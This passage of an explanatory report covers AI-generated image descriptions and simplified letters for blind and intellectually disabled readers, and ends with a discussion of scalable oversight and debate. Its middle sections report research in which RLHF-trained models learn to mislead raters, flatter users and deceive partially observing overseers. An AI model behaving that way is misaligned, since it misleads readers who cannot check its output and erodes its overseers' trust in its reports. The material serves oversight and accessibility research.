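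In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the photo would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and always had her daughter check a photo before she shared it, yet she said she would probably have shared this one as a picture of a skateboarder.

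The second stage was an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Everyone read the same ten tweets and captions, but the researchers randomly varied how they expressed confidence in each caption.

| | Emphasis on being right | Emphasis on being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat…" |
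| Words | "I'm really confident that's a cat…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat…" |

When a caption didn't fit its tweet, people trusted it less if the wording emphasized the chance of error (an average of 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale). They also found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 instead of 3.8 out of 5). Expressing the chance of error in numbers worked about as well as expressing it in words. MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend wording that reminds people the caption might be wrong.

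That is reasonable advice, but the effect was small and probably less certain than it looks. The analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of four tweets as independent, although someone who trusts one caption is likely to trust the next. The wording also didn't reduce trust in captions that fitted their tweets, and some of those were wrong too. One caption, on a tweet asking for wildlife photos, described two otters as a bear swimming. People who heard the chance of error rated the captions that fitted slightly more helpful than other participants did (4.0 against 3.8). So the wording helped people doubt captions they already had reason to suspect, but gave them little protection from believable mistakes.

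A confidence statement can also be wrong. One caption described a horse on a green field and gave only a 2% chance of error, but the photo showed an alligator on a golf course.

Later studies suggest that this is still a problem. In chart tests, Oamen and colleagues found that some models express uncertainty far more often than others, so a confident sentence means different things in different apps. Readers may still take it as a sign of accuracy, as one participant did in a study by Chen and colleagues. Before an app shows confidence levels, its developer should use photos taken by blind people to check that about 80% of the claims it labels "80% likely" are correct. Pointing out a specific disagreement between several descriptions, as in Chen and colleagues' study, also tells readers which detail to check.

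### What a useful notice says

The American Foundation for the Blind wants platforms to say when AI wrote the alt text. Readers have a right to know this, but the six people in the first stage of the 2017 study knew it and still believed wrong captions. A label that is the same everywhere also has little practical use. If the council in the earlier example put "AI-generated, may contain errors" on all 10,000 descriptions, readers still would not know which 800 were faulty.

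A general warning often tells people to check important information. This makes the reader responsible for finding errors, although the publisher has the source and the reader can't use it. The warning may protect the publisher in a dispute, but it doesn't make the output safer.

A notice is more useful if it says who checked what, against which source, and what the reader can do if they are unsure. For the benefits letter, it could say:

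> We used AI to write this letter in easy words. A benefits officer checked the dates, the money and the rules. She checked them against our full letter of 3 March. Three people with learning disabilities tested this letter. If you are not sure what to do, please phone us before 14 March.

The notice has to be in Easy Read too, and the people who test the letter should test the notice with it. Freyer and colleagues warn of a "responsibility gap" when an imprecise simplification of something like a tax letter causes harm and no human was in control of it. A notice that gives the officer's role and the office's phone number helps to close that gap by showing who is responsible, as long as the office accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

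If nobody has checked an output, the notice should say so. For a photo of a medicine box, "AI description, not checked by a person. The AI could not read the expiry date" is better than a general warning, because the reader then knows to ask a pharmacist for the date. On a page with 40 photos, one notice at the top can cover most of the images, so that a blind visitor doesn't have to hear it 40 times. Any image that needs a different notice can have its own.

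"Reviewed by a person" can also mislead. If an editor only shortened the sentences, readers may assume that someone also checked the facts.

Rodgers' article shows how little readers can learn from a short AI label. It ends with an Easy Read version and a note that the author generated it "using artificial intelligence". In the full article, Rodgers says AI can be inaccurate and that some organizations oppose its use for accessible communication. The Easy Read version leaves out both points, although it includes advice to review AI text. It also adds a definition of SSI, a US benefit, as being for people with "low income or few resources". The definition omits the requirement that applicants be disabled, blind or at least 65.

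Rodgers calls human review "nonnegotiable" and may well have reviewed this version, but readers can't tell from the note whether anyone did. Comparing it with the full article wouldn't have exposed the faulty definition of SSI, because the article doesn't define the term. Someone who knew the benefit would have had to check the definition, and a good note would have told readers whether that had happened.

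### Links to the source and ways to correct mistakes

Silverman and colleagues recommend that developers give people ways to confirm AI outputs, especially blind people who can't easily tell whether a description is right. A link to the original image partly does this, because the reader can send the image to a friend or run it through another app. The full-size file is preferable, since small print may be unreadable in a reduced copy.

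The original of a simplified letter is mainly useful to a relative, support worker or adviser helping the reader. Linking each simplified sentence to the matching passage would save these helpers a lot of searching, but they could still miss an exception that the simplification left out, because no sentence would link to it. The publisher could also mark the omitted parts of the original so that helpers can read those first.

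The publisher should decide in advance what happens if the two versions conflict. A rule that only the original counts, which many would prefer, leaves readers to suffer the consequences of mistakes they couldn't have found. Suppose the simplified letter gives the deadline as 14 May instead of 14 March. If the office promises to honour the later date, the reader won't lose their benefit because of the mistake, though the office will have some inconvenience. The promise also gives the office a good reason to check its letters properly.

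Readers need an easy way to report problems, such as a button that works with a screen reader or a phone number that a person answers. A reader who says "This doesn't sound right" shouldn't have to prove there is an error before the office checks the source. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can't report an omission they don't know about.

Correcting the web page doesn't help someone who has already read the old version. If a mistake affected a date, a payment or a medicine, the publisher should contact the people who received it, say what changed and give them more time to act. It should also look for the same mistake in other outputs from the same model. None of this works for descriptions that a phone generates, since the publisher never sees them. The publisher can still provide good alt text, which the reader can compare with the phone's version.

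### Standards and law in late 2026

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) have three levels, from A, the most basic, to AAA. Alt text that serves the same purpose as the image is a Level A requirement. The guidelines don't specify who or what must write it, so AI-written alt text can comply if it is correct. Alt text that misstates a dose shown in the image fails this requirement, even if the page passes automatic checks because the alt text isn't empty. Providing an easier version of a difficult text is a Level AAA requirement, and laws based on WCAG usually require only Levels A and AA.

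W3C's Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines also cover the software that people use to make web pages. If such a tool suggests missing alt text while an author is working, the author must be able to accept, change or reject the suggestion before it goes into the page. This lets authors review suggestions, but they can still accept every one without looking at the image.

A 2024 US rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local government websites and apps to meet WCAG at Levels A and AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delayed each deadline by a year. Governments serving at least 50,000 people now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until April 26, 2028. Those dates still stood in late November 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Web accessibility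 is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026). The rule also covers websites and apps that contractors provide.

Oglesby's *DOJ Extends ADA Digital Accessibility Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments* explains that the requirements haven't changed. They still could, because the department plans to look for ways to reduce the cost of compliance, according to the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026). Meanwhile, an older duty under the Act already requires governments to communicate effectively with disabled people. A council with thousands of undescribed images and an April deadline could fill the empty fields by generating all the alt text in one weekend, but it would still be responsible for any descriptions that were wrong.

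The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers many consumer products and services, including online shops, e-books and banking, though very small service companies are exempt. Banks must keep their information for consumers at or below B2, an upper-intermediate level of language. B2 is much harder than Easy Read, so a bank's text can comply and still be too hard for many people with intellectual disabilities.

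These laws generally don't require publishers to test texts with people with intellectual disabilities, but Easy Read guidelines such as Inclusion Europe's do. An organization that publishes untested AI text as "Easy Read" may therefore be breaking those guidelines without breaking accessibility law.

False claims about accessibility can still be illegal. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, which sells an AI tool for websites, to pay $1 million over allegations that it misled customers by claiming the tool could make any website comply with WCAG. The final order bars the company from making such claims without evidence. The case was about advertising to website owners, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a blind person relies on a wrong description. But it gives companies a good reason not to promise that AI has made a website accessible, or that a person has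 checked its descriptions, unless they can prove it.

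## What happens when models are trained on ratings from readers who cannot check

Developers can use readers' feedback to find a model's mistakes and to train the next version to produce more of what readers rate highly. But a high rating from someone who can't check an output shows only that it seemed right to them, so training on such ratings can make errors more convincing without making them less common.

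### How preferences train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The model writes two outputs for the same image or text, and a person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of pairs.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each output a score.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty that stops it from changing too much.

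The second step relies on a formula for how people choose. If outputs A and B are worth G(A) and G(B) to the rater, the chance that they pick A is

σ(β × (G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how consistently they pick the output they value more. If the two are worth the same, the chance is 50%. With β = 5 and a gap of 0.3, it is 82%. The reward model works backwards from the choices to the gaps.

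A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the first model without a separate reward model, making preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. Neither method checks facts, so if a description gives the wrong dose, the ratings can discourage that only if the rater notices.

### When the rater sees only the output

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the rater sees only part of what happened. For an image description, let s be the whole situation (the photo and the description) and o the part that a blind rater gets (the description alone). G(s) is what the description is really worth to them. Since they can't see the photo, they form a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability they give to each situation s′ that could lie behind the description. They then value the description at its average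 worth under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

A model's policy, π, is its way of responding. J(π) is the average of G over the policy's outputs, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. The developer wants a high J, but Lang and colleagues show that RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs, even with unlimited ratings from people who choose in line with their beliefs. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore doesn't fix the problem.

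Suppose glare hides the strength on a box of ibuprofen. An app can guess "Ibuprofen 400 mg", or it can say "Ibuprofen, but glare hides the strength." Say a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −3, and the cautious description is always worth 0.5. The guess is right 75% of the time, but the reader believes it is right 95% of the time.

| Description | Real value (J) | Value to the reader (J_obs) |
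|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reader prefers the specific description, so training pushes the app towards guessing. If it always guesses, its average value to the reader rises from 0.5 to 0.80 while its real value falls from 0.5 to 0. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see an improvement.

Even a careful reader can make this mistake. The app might get the strength right on 95% of the boxes they photograph, but on only 75% of those with glare. The reader will prefer the guess whenever they think it is more than 87.5% likely to be right. Because they can't see the glare, they can rely on the 95% figure and prefer the guess even when it is only 75% likely to be right.

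A reader who knew the 75% figure would value the guess at 0 and choose the cautious description. Lang and colleagues point out that J_obs equals J if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value an output too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues define an error for each:

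- Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the outputs of a policy π. Both failures are defined by comparing π with a reference policy, π_ref.

Deceptive inflation occurs when raters score a model higher than the reference model, J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref), and also overestimate it more on average, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref). In the ibuprofen example, the reader values a wrong guess at 0.80 when it is worth −3, an overestimate of 3.80. A quarter of the guesses are wrong, so the average overestimate is 0.95, compared with 0 for the cautious description. Guessing also has the higher J_obs, so it meets both conditions. The definition doesn't require intent.

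Overjustification means that the model reassures raters in a way that leaves them worse off. Formally, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). This means that raters underestimate the model less on average than they would the reference policy, but its true performance is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the model to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard and leaves no time to plan what to do next.

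Suppose the image description "A tin of kidney beans" is correct and has a real value of 0.9, but the reader suspects that it leaves something out and rates it 0.5. A longer version also describes the lettering, the shadows and the kitchen counter. Its real value is only 0.7, because it takes half a minute to hear, but it removes the reader's doubt, so they rate it 0.7. Training on these ratings favours the longer version. The reader's underestimate falls from 0.4 to 0, but the real value also falls, from 0.9 to 0.7.

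Suppose the same situation always looks the same to the rater, and training favours a policy that isn't one of the truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that training doesn't favour. The result extends to DPO. But it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data, and real training may stop well short of that. It also doesn't establish how large the failures will be.

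### How blind and sighted people rated the same answers

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that blind raters overestimate some answers. The researchers collected answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. The answers came from GPT-4V, an early version of Gemini, and people experienced in describing images. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then rated them.

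The blind raters judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Their ratings averaged 0.84 out of 1 and were high for all three sources. Sighted raters who could see the photos judged whether the answers were correct, and rated Gemini's significantly lower than the others because they contained wrong information. The two groups were asked slightly different questions, but the difference in quality that the sighted raters noticed hardly showed in the blind raters' scores.

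Interviews suggested why. Blind raters took extensive detail as a sign that an answer was correct and had less trust in answers that expressed uncertainty. GPT-4V and the human describers often mentioned that a photo was unclear. Gemini seldom did, so raters trusted its answers even though they were short.

Gemini's confidence was a poor reason to trust its answers. In a larger set of 600 questions, online workers had marked 230 as unanswerable from the photo, and Gemini declined to answer only 14% of those. Telling it to decline when the photo didn't show the answer raised this to 51%. Some of the extra refusals may have been unnecessary, since the experienced describers answered 99 of the 230. But if blind raters trust hesitant answers less, training on their ratings could undo much of the instruction's effect.

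Blind raters also found GPT-4V's answers less relevant than Gemini's because GPT-4V included extra details, such as a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour. If training rewarded such detail because it inspires trust, the result would closely resemble overjustification.

A developer can't reproduce blind people's judgments by hiding the photo from sighted raters. Huh and colleagues found that blind raters tended to consider incorrect answers more plausible and extra details less relevant than sighted raters did.

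Huh and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. Nobody seems to have counted a description model's errors before and after training it on blind users' ratings alone, so the evidence on what such training does comes from other tasks.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested two small models before and after this kind of training. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote computer programs. The training scores imitated human judgment. For programs, the score depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

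The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points after training, but the models got hardly any better at the tasks. The evaluators accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Source of the training score | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
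|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training.

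Training removed the signs that people use to spot the model's mistakes. Before training, its wrong answers often contradicted themselves or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, their arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read but could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct output. These models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often, so the problem came from the ratings rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

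These evaluators could look at the passage but lacked time, while a blind reader can't look at the photo at all. Training should therefore more easily produce descriptions that mislead blind readers. But most image descriptions don't argue for a conclusion, so there is less rhetoric for training to improve. The models were also small and are now old.

Later studies found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In the paper's Marketplace test, it also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Of these, paltering is most like the simplified benefits letter, in which every sentence is true but the exception for people in hospital is missing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how preference data can make a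 model agree with its users too readily. If a blind person asks, "These are the 200 mg ones, aren't they?", such a model might say yes even when they are not.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports the most extreme result. AI agents trained for success on three tasks, in which the rater saw only part of the work, deceived the rater nearly 100% of the time in all three. A new training method brought the rate close to zero. But in one task, the resulting agent got low scores from the reward model because it always admitted its mistakes, so a developer choosing between the agents by that score would have rejected the honest one.

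### Correcting for what the rater believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops one possible remedy, which is to estimate what raters believe and allow for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in small simulations in which an AI installed software and could hide error messages from the user. When they gave the training process the rater's exact beliefs, in three of four cases it found the best policy, which ordinary RLHF had missed.

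In the fourth case, the ratings were compatible with more than one set of values. The ibuprofen example has the same problem. Even if the developer knows that the reader is 95% sure of the guess, the developer can't tell from the reader's choice how much they mind a wrong strength. A reader who values a right answer at 1 and a wrong one at −3 gets an average value of 0.80 from the guess, so they will choose it just as often as a reader who values both at 0.80.

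The developer could ask blind people how bad a wrong dose would be for them, since they can answer that without seeing the photos. But someone who can see the photos still has to find out how often the guess is wrong.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees the likely consequences of an output before judging it. A reader might rate the simplified benefits letter highly, then change their mind after learning that the office had suspended the payments of someone in hospital. This could work well for omissions, which are hard to notice in the letter itself. However, whoever writes the simulation must know about the exception to include that outcome, so somebody has to read the original first.

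### Training on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities

Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train models that simplify German news sentences. Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities compared pairs of simplifications on a tablet and chose the one they understood better. The researchers hid the original sentence to make the task easier, so participants judged only how easy each version was to understand.

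They checked fidelity beforehand. Thirteen people with a background in language technology looked through 20 AI simplifications of each sentence and picked two that followed from the original. Checking fidelity first is sensible, but the check wasn't perfect. A screenshot of the tool shows two simplifications of a sentence that describes an Austrian politician as a member of parliament and the former treasurer of an association. One says the association was his party, and the other calls him a former member of parliament. The original supports neither claim.

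The people who made the pairs also recorded whether both versions contained the same amount of information. A sentence is usually easier to read without an awkward condition, so if only one version keeps the condition, readers may choose the other, and training will then reward the omission. If both contain the same information, the choice is mostly about wording. Gao and colleagues trained some models on only the equal pairs, but their main evaluation used models trained on all the pairs.

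The participants' choices were very inconsistent. Some pairs came up twice, and the researchers measured how consistently each person repeated their choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ten participants with results scored between −0.05 and 0.30, while four simplification experts scored between 0.38 and 0.76. Agreement between different participants was almost exactly at chance. Participants also chose the right-hand text about 63% of the time, although the order was random.

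Perhaps both versions were often equally easy, or some participants pressed a button without reading closely. Difficulty ratings from similar readers have been unreliable too. Whatever the reason, a model can't learn much from choices that are close to random. Moreno and Martínez conclude from the final evaluation that DPO was effective for this kind of personalization and that researchers need better ways to find out what these readers prefer, though the second conclusion seems safer than the first.

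### Training on sighted people's ratings for blind readers

For *Sightation Counts* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues had 30 sighted people rate about 4,000 AI descriptions of 1,000 school science diagrams for factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity. They used these judgments to train two small models with DPO. Eight blind or low-vision teachers then rated how useful the new descriptions would be, for example as a summary or for answering questions about the diagram.

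Training raised the smaller model's average rating from the blind teachers by 0.49 standard deviations but lowered the larger one's by 0.17. When the researchers combined training with a prompt that pointed out important parts of the diagram, both models did better than their untrained versions without the prompt. With only eight teachers, differences of this size are uncertain. The researchers used the teachers' ratings to test the models, not to train them, and the ratings can't show whether the descriptions became more accurate.

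Sighted raters can penalize a false description, but the way a developer combines their ratings can cancel out the penalty. For some pairs of descriptions, Kang and colleagues averaged each description's four ratings and preferred the one with the higher average. A description that scored 2 for factuality and 5 for everything else would average 4.25 and beat one that scored 5 for factuality and 4, 4 and 3 for the rest, which would average 4.0.

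Another of their methods could be very useful against omissions. The sighted raters marked the best sentence in each description. The researchers then deleted that sentence to make a worse version and a different sentence to make a better one. Both versions were one sentence shorter than the original, so the model had to learn which information matters instead of learning to prefer longer descriptions. For the benefits letter, a developer could pair a worse version that drops the hospital exception with a better one that drops "regulation 12".

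*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) involved blind people at an earlier stage. Its researchers first studied which descriptions blind and low-vision people preferred for getting around, then turned the findings into guidelines for a larger group of sighted raters. This lets blind and low-vision people's preferences influence more ratings. But if they prefer confident wording, the guidelines could lead sighted raters to favor it too, unless the guidelines also require raters to reject false claims.

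### Split feedback

These studies point towards a stricter division of labour. Source-checkers, who can see the image or understand the original, score fidelity. Intended readers score usefulness. For the benefits letter, their reviews could feed into training like this:

1. A benefits officer checks several AI versions against the original and fails any with a serious error or omission.
2. People with intellectual disabilities test only the versions that passed, and say which one they prefer.
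3. The developer trains the model to prefer any version that passed over any that failed, and to follow the readers' judgments among those that passed.

The readers' choices can't reward a missing exception that the officer caught, because they never see that version.

The source-checkers need to record how serious each error is, as well as which output is better. In the ibuprofen example, a sighted rater who compared the two descriptions with the box would choose the specific one whenever its guess was right, which is 75% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, it will learn to score guessing higher. If the rater instead gives each right guess 1 and each wrong guess −3, guessing averages 0 and the cautious description scores higher.

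*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions for videos, includes a questionnaire that could be a starting point. Sighted raters use it to judge coverage, accuracy and relevance separately. The second-best answer for coverage requires only that most of the important information is there, so the questionnaire would need an extra option for failing an output over a single omission.

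A developer can also measure how much not seeing the source affects ratings. Kreiss and colleagues had sighted people rate image descriptions before and after seeing the image. If a description's average rating falls sharply once raters see the image, the description had seemed better than it was. Sighted people's first ratings differ from blind people's, so the drop gives only a rough idea of how much a blind reader would overestimate the description.

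Nobody seems to have trained a description or simplification model with full split feedback, in which the model learns from both checkers and intended readers. As in any human review, the checkers would miss some errors, and training could favour the kinds of error they miss. Checking photos from people's homes would also mean showing strangers a user's letters or medicines.

For facts such as a medicine's strength, developers could avoid both problems by photographing products whose labels they already know, including some photos with glare, blur or half the name out of the frame. They could then base the training score on whether the description was correct. Models trained on that kind of score misled people far less in experiments by Wen and colleagues. When the photo hides the strength, the correct description would say that it can't be read.

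## What scalable oversight methods offer here, and where the comparison fails

Some scalable oversight methods could help readers who rely on AI descriptions and simplifications. But researchers designed them for AI output that nobody can easily check, and a blind person can often ask a sighted person.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure how well a supervision method works, but people who know the right answers don't need the method. Bowman and colleagues describe a way around this problem called sandwiching, which they take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task that an AI can do better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end.

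In the full version, the non-experts keep adjusting the AI until they are convinced it does the task properly, and the experts then check whether they are right. If they aren't, the researchers change the method and start again. The goal is a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, because with a superhuman AI there would be no experts to correct them.

In Bowman and colleagues' simpler first experiment, participants could only chat with the AI, and answer keys from existing tests replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. Another had at most five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words before answering questions about it. With the AI's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The test was small, with 100 questions and four people's results for each task.

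*Confirmation bias* reports a less encouraging result from its first study, in which 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from an AI. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time and the people's answers 71%, so the people would have done better to copy the AI. The paper also reanalyses Bowman and colleagues' data and finds that participants did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Some of the original success may have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the AI on the rest. A blind person who knows nothing about what is in a photo could only trust the AI.

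### An experiment with blind participants

Nobody seems to have run a sandwiching experiment on image descriptions. In one possible design, blind participants could judge the descriptions with help from an AI assistant, and researchers could check their judgments against answers from sighted annotators.

1. Researchers collect photos that blind people have taken and agreed to share, and a current model describes each one.
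2. Two sighted annotators separately compare every claim with the photo and list anything important that is missing. A third settles their disagreements. Participants hear none of this until the end.
3. Blind participants accept or reject each claim and say how sure they are.
4. They then make a decision based on the description, such as whether someone with a stomach ulcer can take the tablets. "I would ask someone" is a possible answer.

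The fourth step is meant to catch omissions, since nobody can reject a claim that the description doesn't contain. Participants would work under several conditions, each with different photos.

| Condition | What the participant gets besides the description | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | How well people do without help |
| Warning | A reminder that some claims are wrong | The effect of suspicion |
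| Questions | An AI that answers questions about the photo | The simple help that Bowman and colleagues tried |
| Critique | A second AI's objections, if it has any | Whether real objections help |
| Sham critique | Similar objections to claims chosen at random | Whether people reject whatever an AI objects to |
| Debate | Two AIs arguing about a disputed claim | Whether argument adds anything to a critique |
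| Sighted helper | A short call with a volunteer who can see the photo | What ordinary help achieves |

The researchers should rotate the photos across conditions, so that no condition looks better just because its photos were easier. They should also keep the share of false claims close to what people meet in daily life. If half of the claims were false, participants would learn to be far more suspicious than they should be at home.

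The sham critique is the main control because a tool that only lowers trust can look like one that improves error detection. When Chen and colleagues let blind people compare several descriptions, the comparison exposed errors but also lowered trust in general.

| | False claims rejected | Correct claims rejected | Judgments that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | – |
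| No help | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 78% | 0.76 |
| Tool A | 14 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Tool B | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 84% | 1.53 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart, whatever their general level of suspicion:

d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of correct claims rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Tool A more than doubles the number of false claims that people reject, which a developer could advertise, but people also reject half of the correct claims, and their d′ is lower than with no help. People catch slightly fewer errors with Tool B, but it is much better. If the real critique raises d′ and the sham one doesn't, the real critique's objections contain useful information. If both only make people reject more claims, the critique is just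 making people more doubtful.

The first row also matters because, without help, these participants are right less often than someone who believes everything, as happened to the people in *Confirmation bias*. A method should have to do better than that row before anyone recommends it.

### Debate over a passage that the judge can't read

The best-known proposal for helping a weaker judge is debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested in *AI safety via debate* that two AIs argue in front of a person, who decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would usually win.

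Their first experiment used images that the judge couldn't see. Two AI debaters looked at a handwritten digit, and each named a digit and revealed three pixels. The judge, a small image-recognition model, was right 59.4% of the time when it named the digit from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate a little, because the judge in the debate chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend.

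Later experiments used text instead of pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote from a source that the judges had only limited access to. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test so far to a blind person's situation. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of an AI model that had read the story debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

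| Help for the judge | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The debaters could quote from the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. These quotations seem to have mattered a great deal. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and rose when they could quote but not argue. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

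Human judges' confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were right. But blind people in the grocery test were almost as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. If debate made blind readers' confidence a better guide, they could accept the answers they felt sure of and ask a person about the rest.

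The 10-point gain over a single adviser probably doesn't apply to ordinary apps. The experiment assigned its adviser the wrong answer half the time, which doesn't happen to a description app, so the app should be a better adviser.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) returned to debates about images. Pairs of small vision-language models debated a picture only when they disagreed, and each defended its own answer. A text-only AI judged the debates from the models' descriptions and arguments. On the disputed questions, the weakest model was right 30.7% of the time alone, while debates involving it reached the right answer 59.3% of the time. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.0% and 60.5%, so anyone with access to that model would have gained much less from debate.

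The debate had no equivalent of a verified quotation, and Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description. This kind of debate also misses errors that both models make, because two models that misread a dose in the same way do not disagree. The judge was a model without access to the image, which is a poor stand-in for a blind person who has memories, other senses and the medicine box in their hand.

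A single critique is a shorter alternative. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve a programming or logic problem, a second agree or disagree, and a weaker AI judge the solution. The critic improved the verdicts in three of the five groups of models tested. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions than when it heard only from the solver, and it rejected about as many good ones. Tool B shows the same pattern. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a blind listener might not need to hear further rounds.

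The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. Those judges could see the problem and the solution. A blind reader who is told that the box is labelled 400 mg, not 200, has to take somebody's word for it unless the objection comes with evidence they can use. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI critics helped people find flaws but sometimes invented them.

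Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after a debate, accuracy was not much better than a coin toss. The topics and the choice of participants may explain much of the gap between this result and Khan and colleagues' 88%. Another likely reason is that these debaters had no hidden passage to quote from.

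AI judges did worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. An app developer who wants an AI to judge the debate and give the blind user only the verdict therefore has good reason to test that carefully first.

Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative presentation moved 369 people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

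### What could replace a quotation for an image

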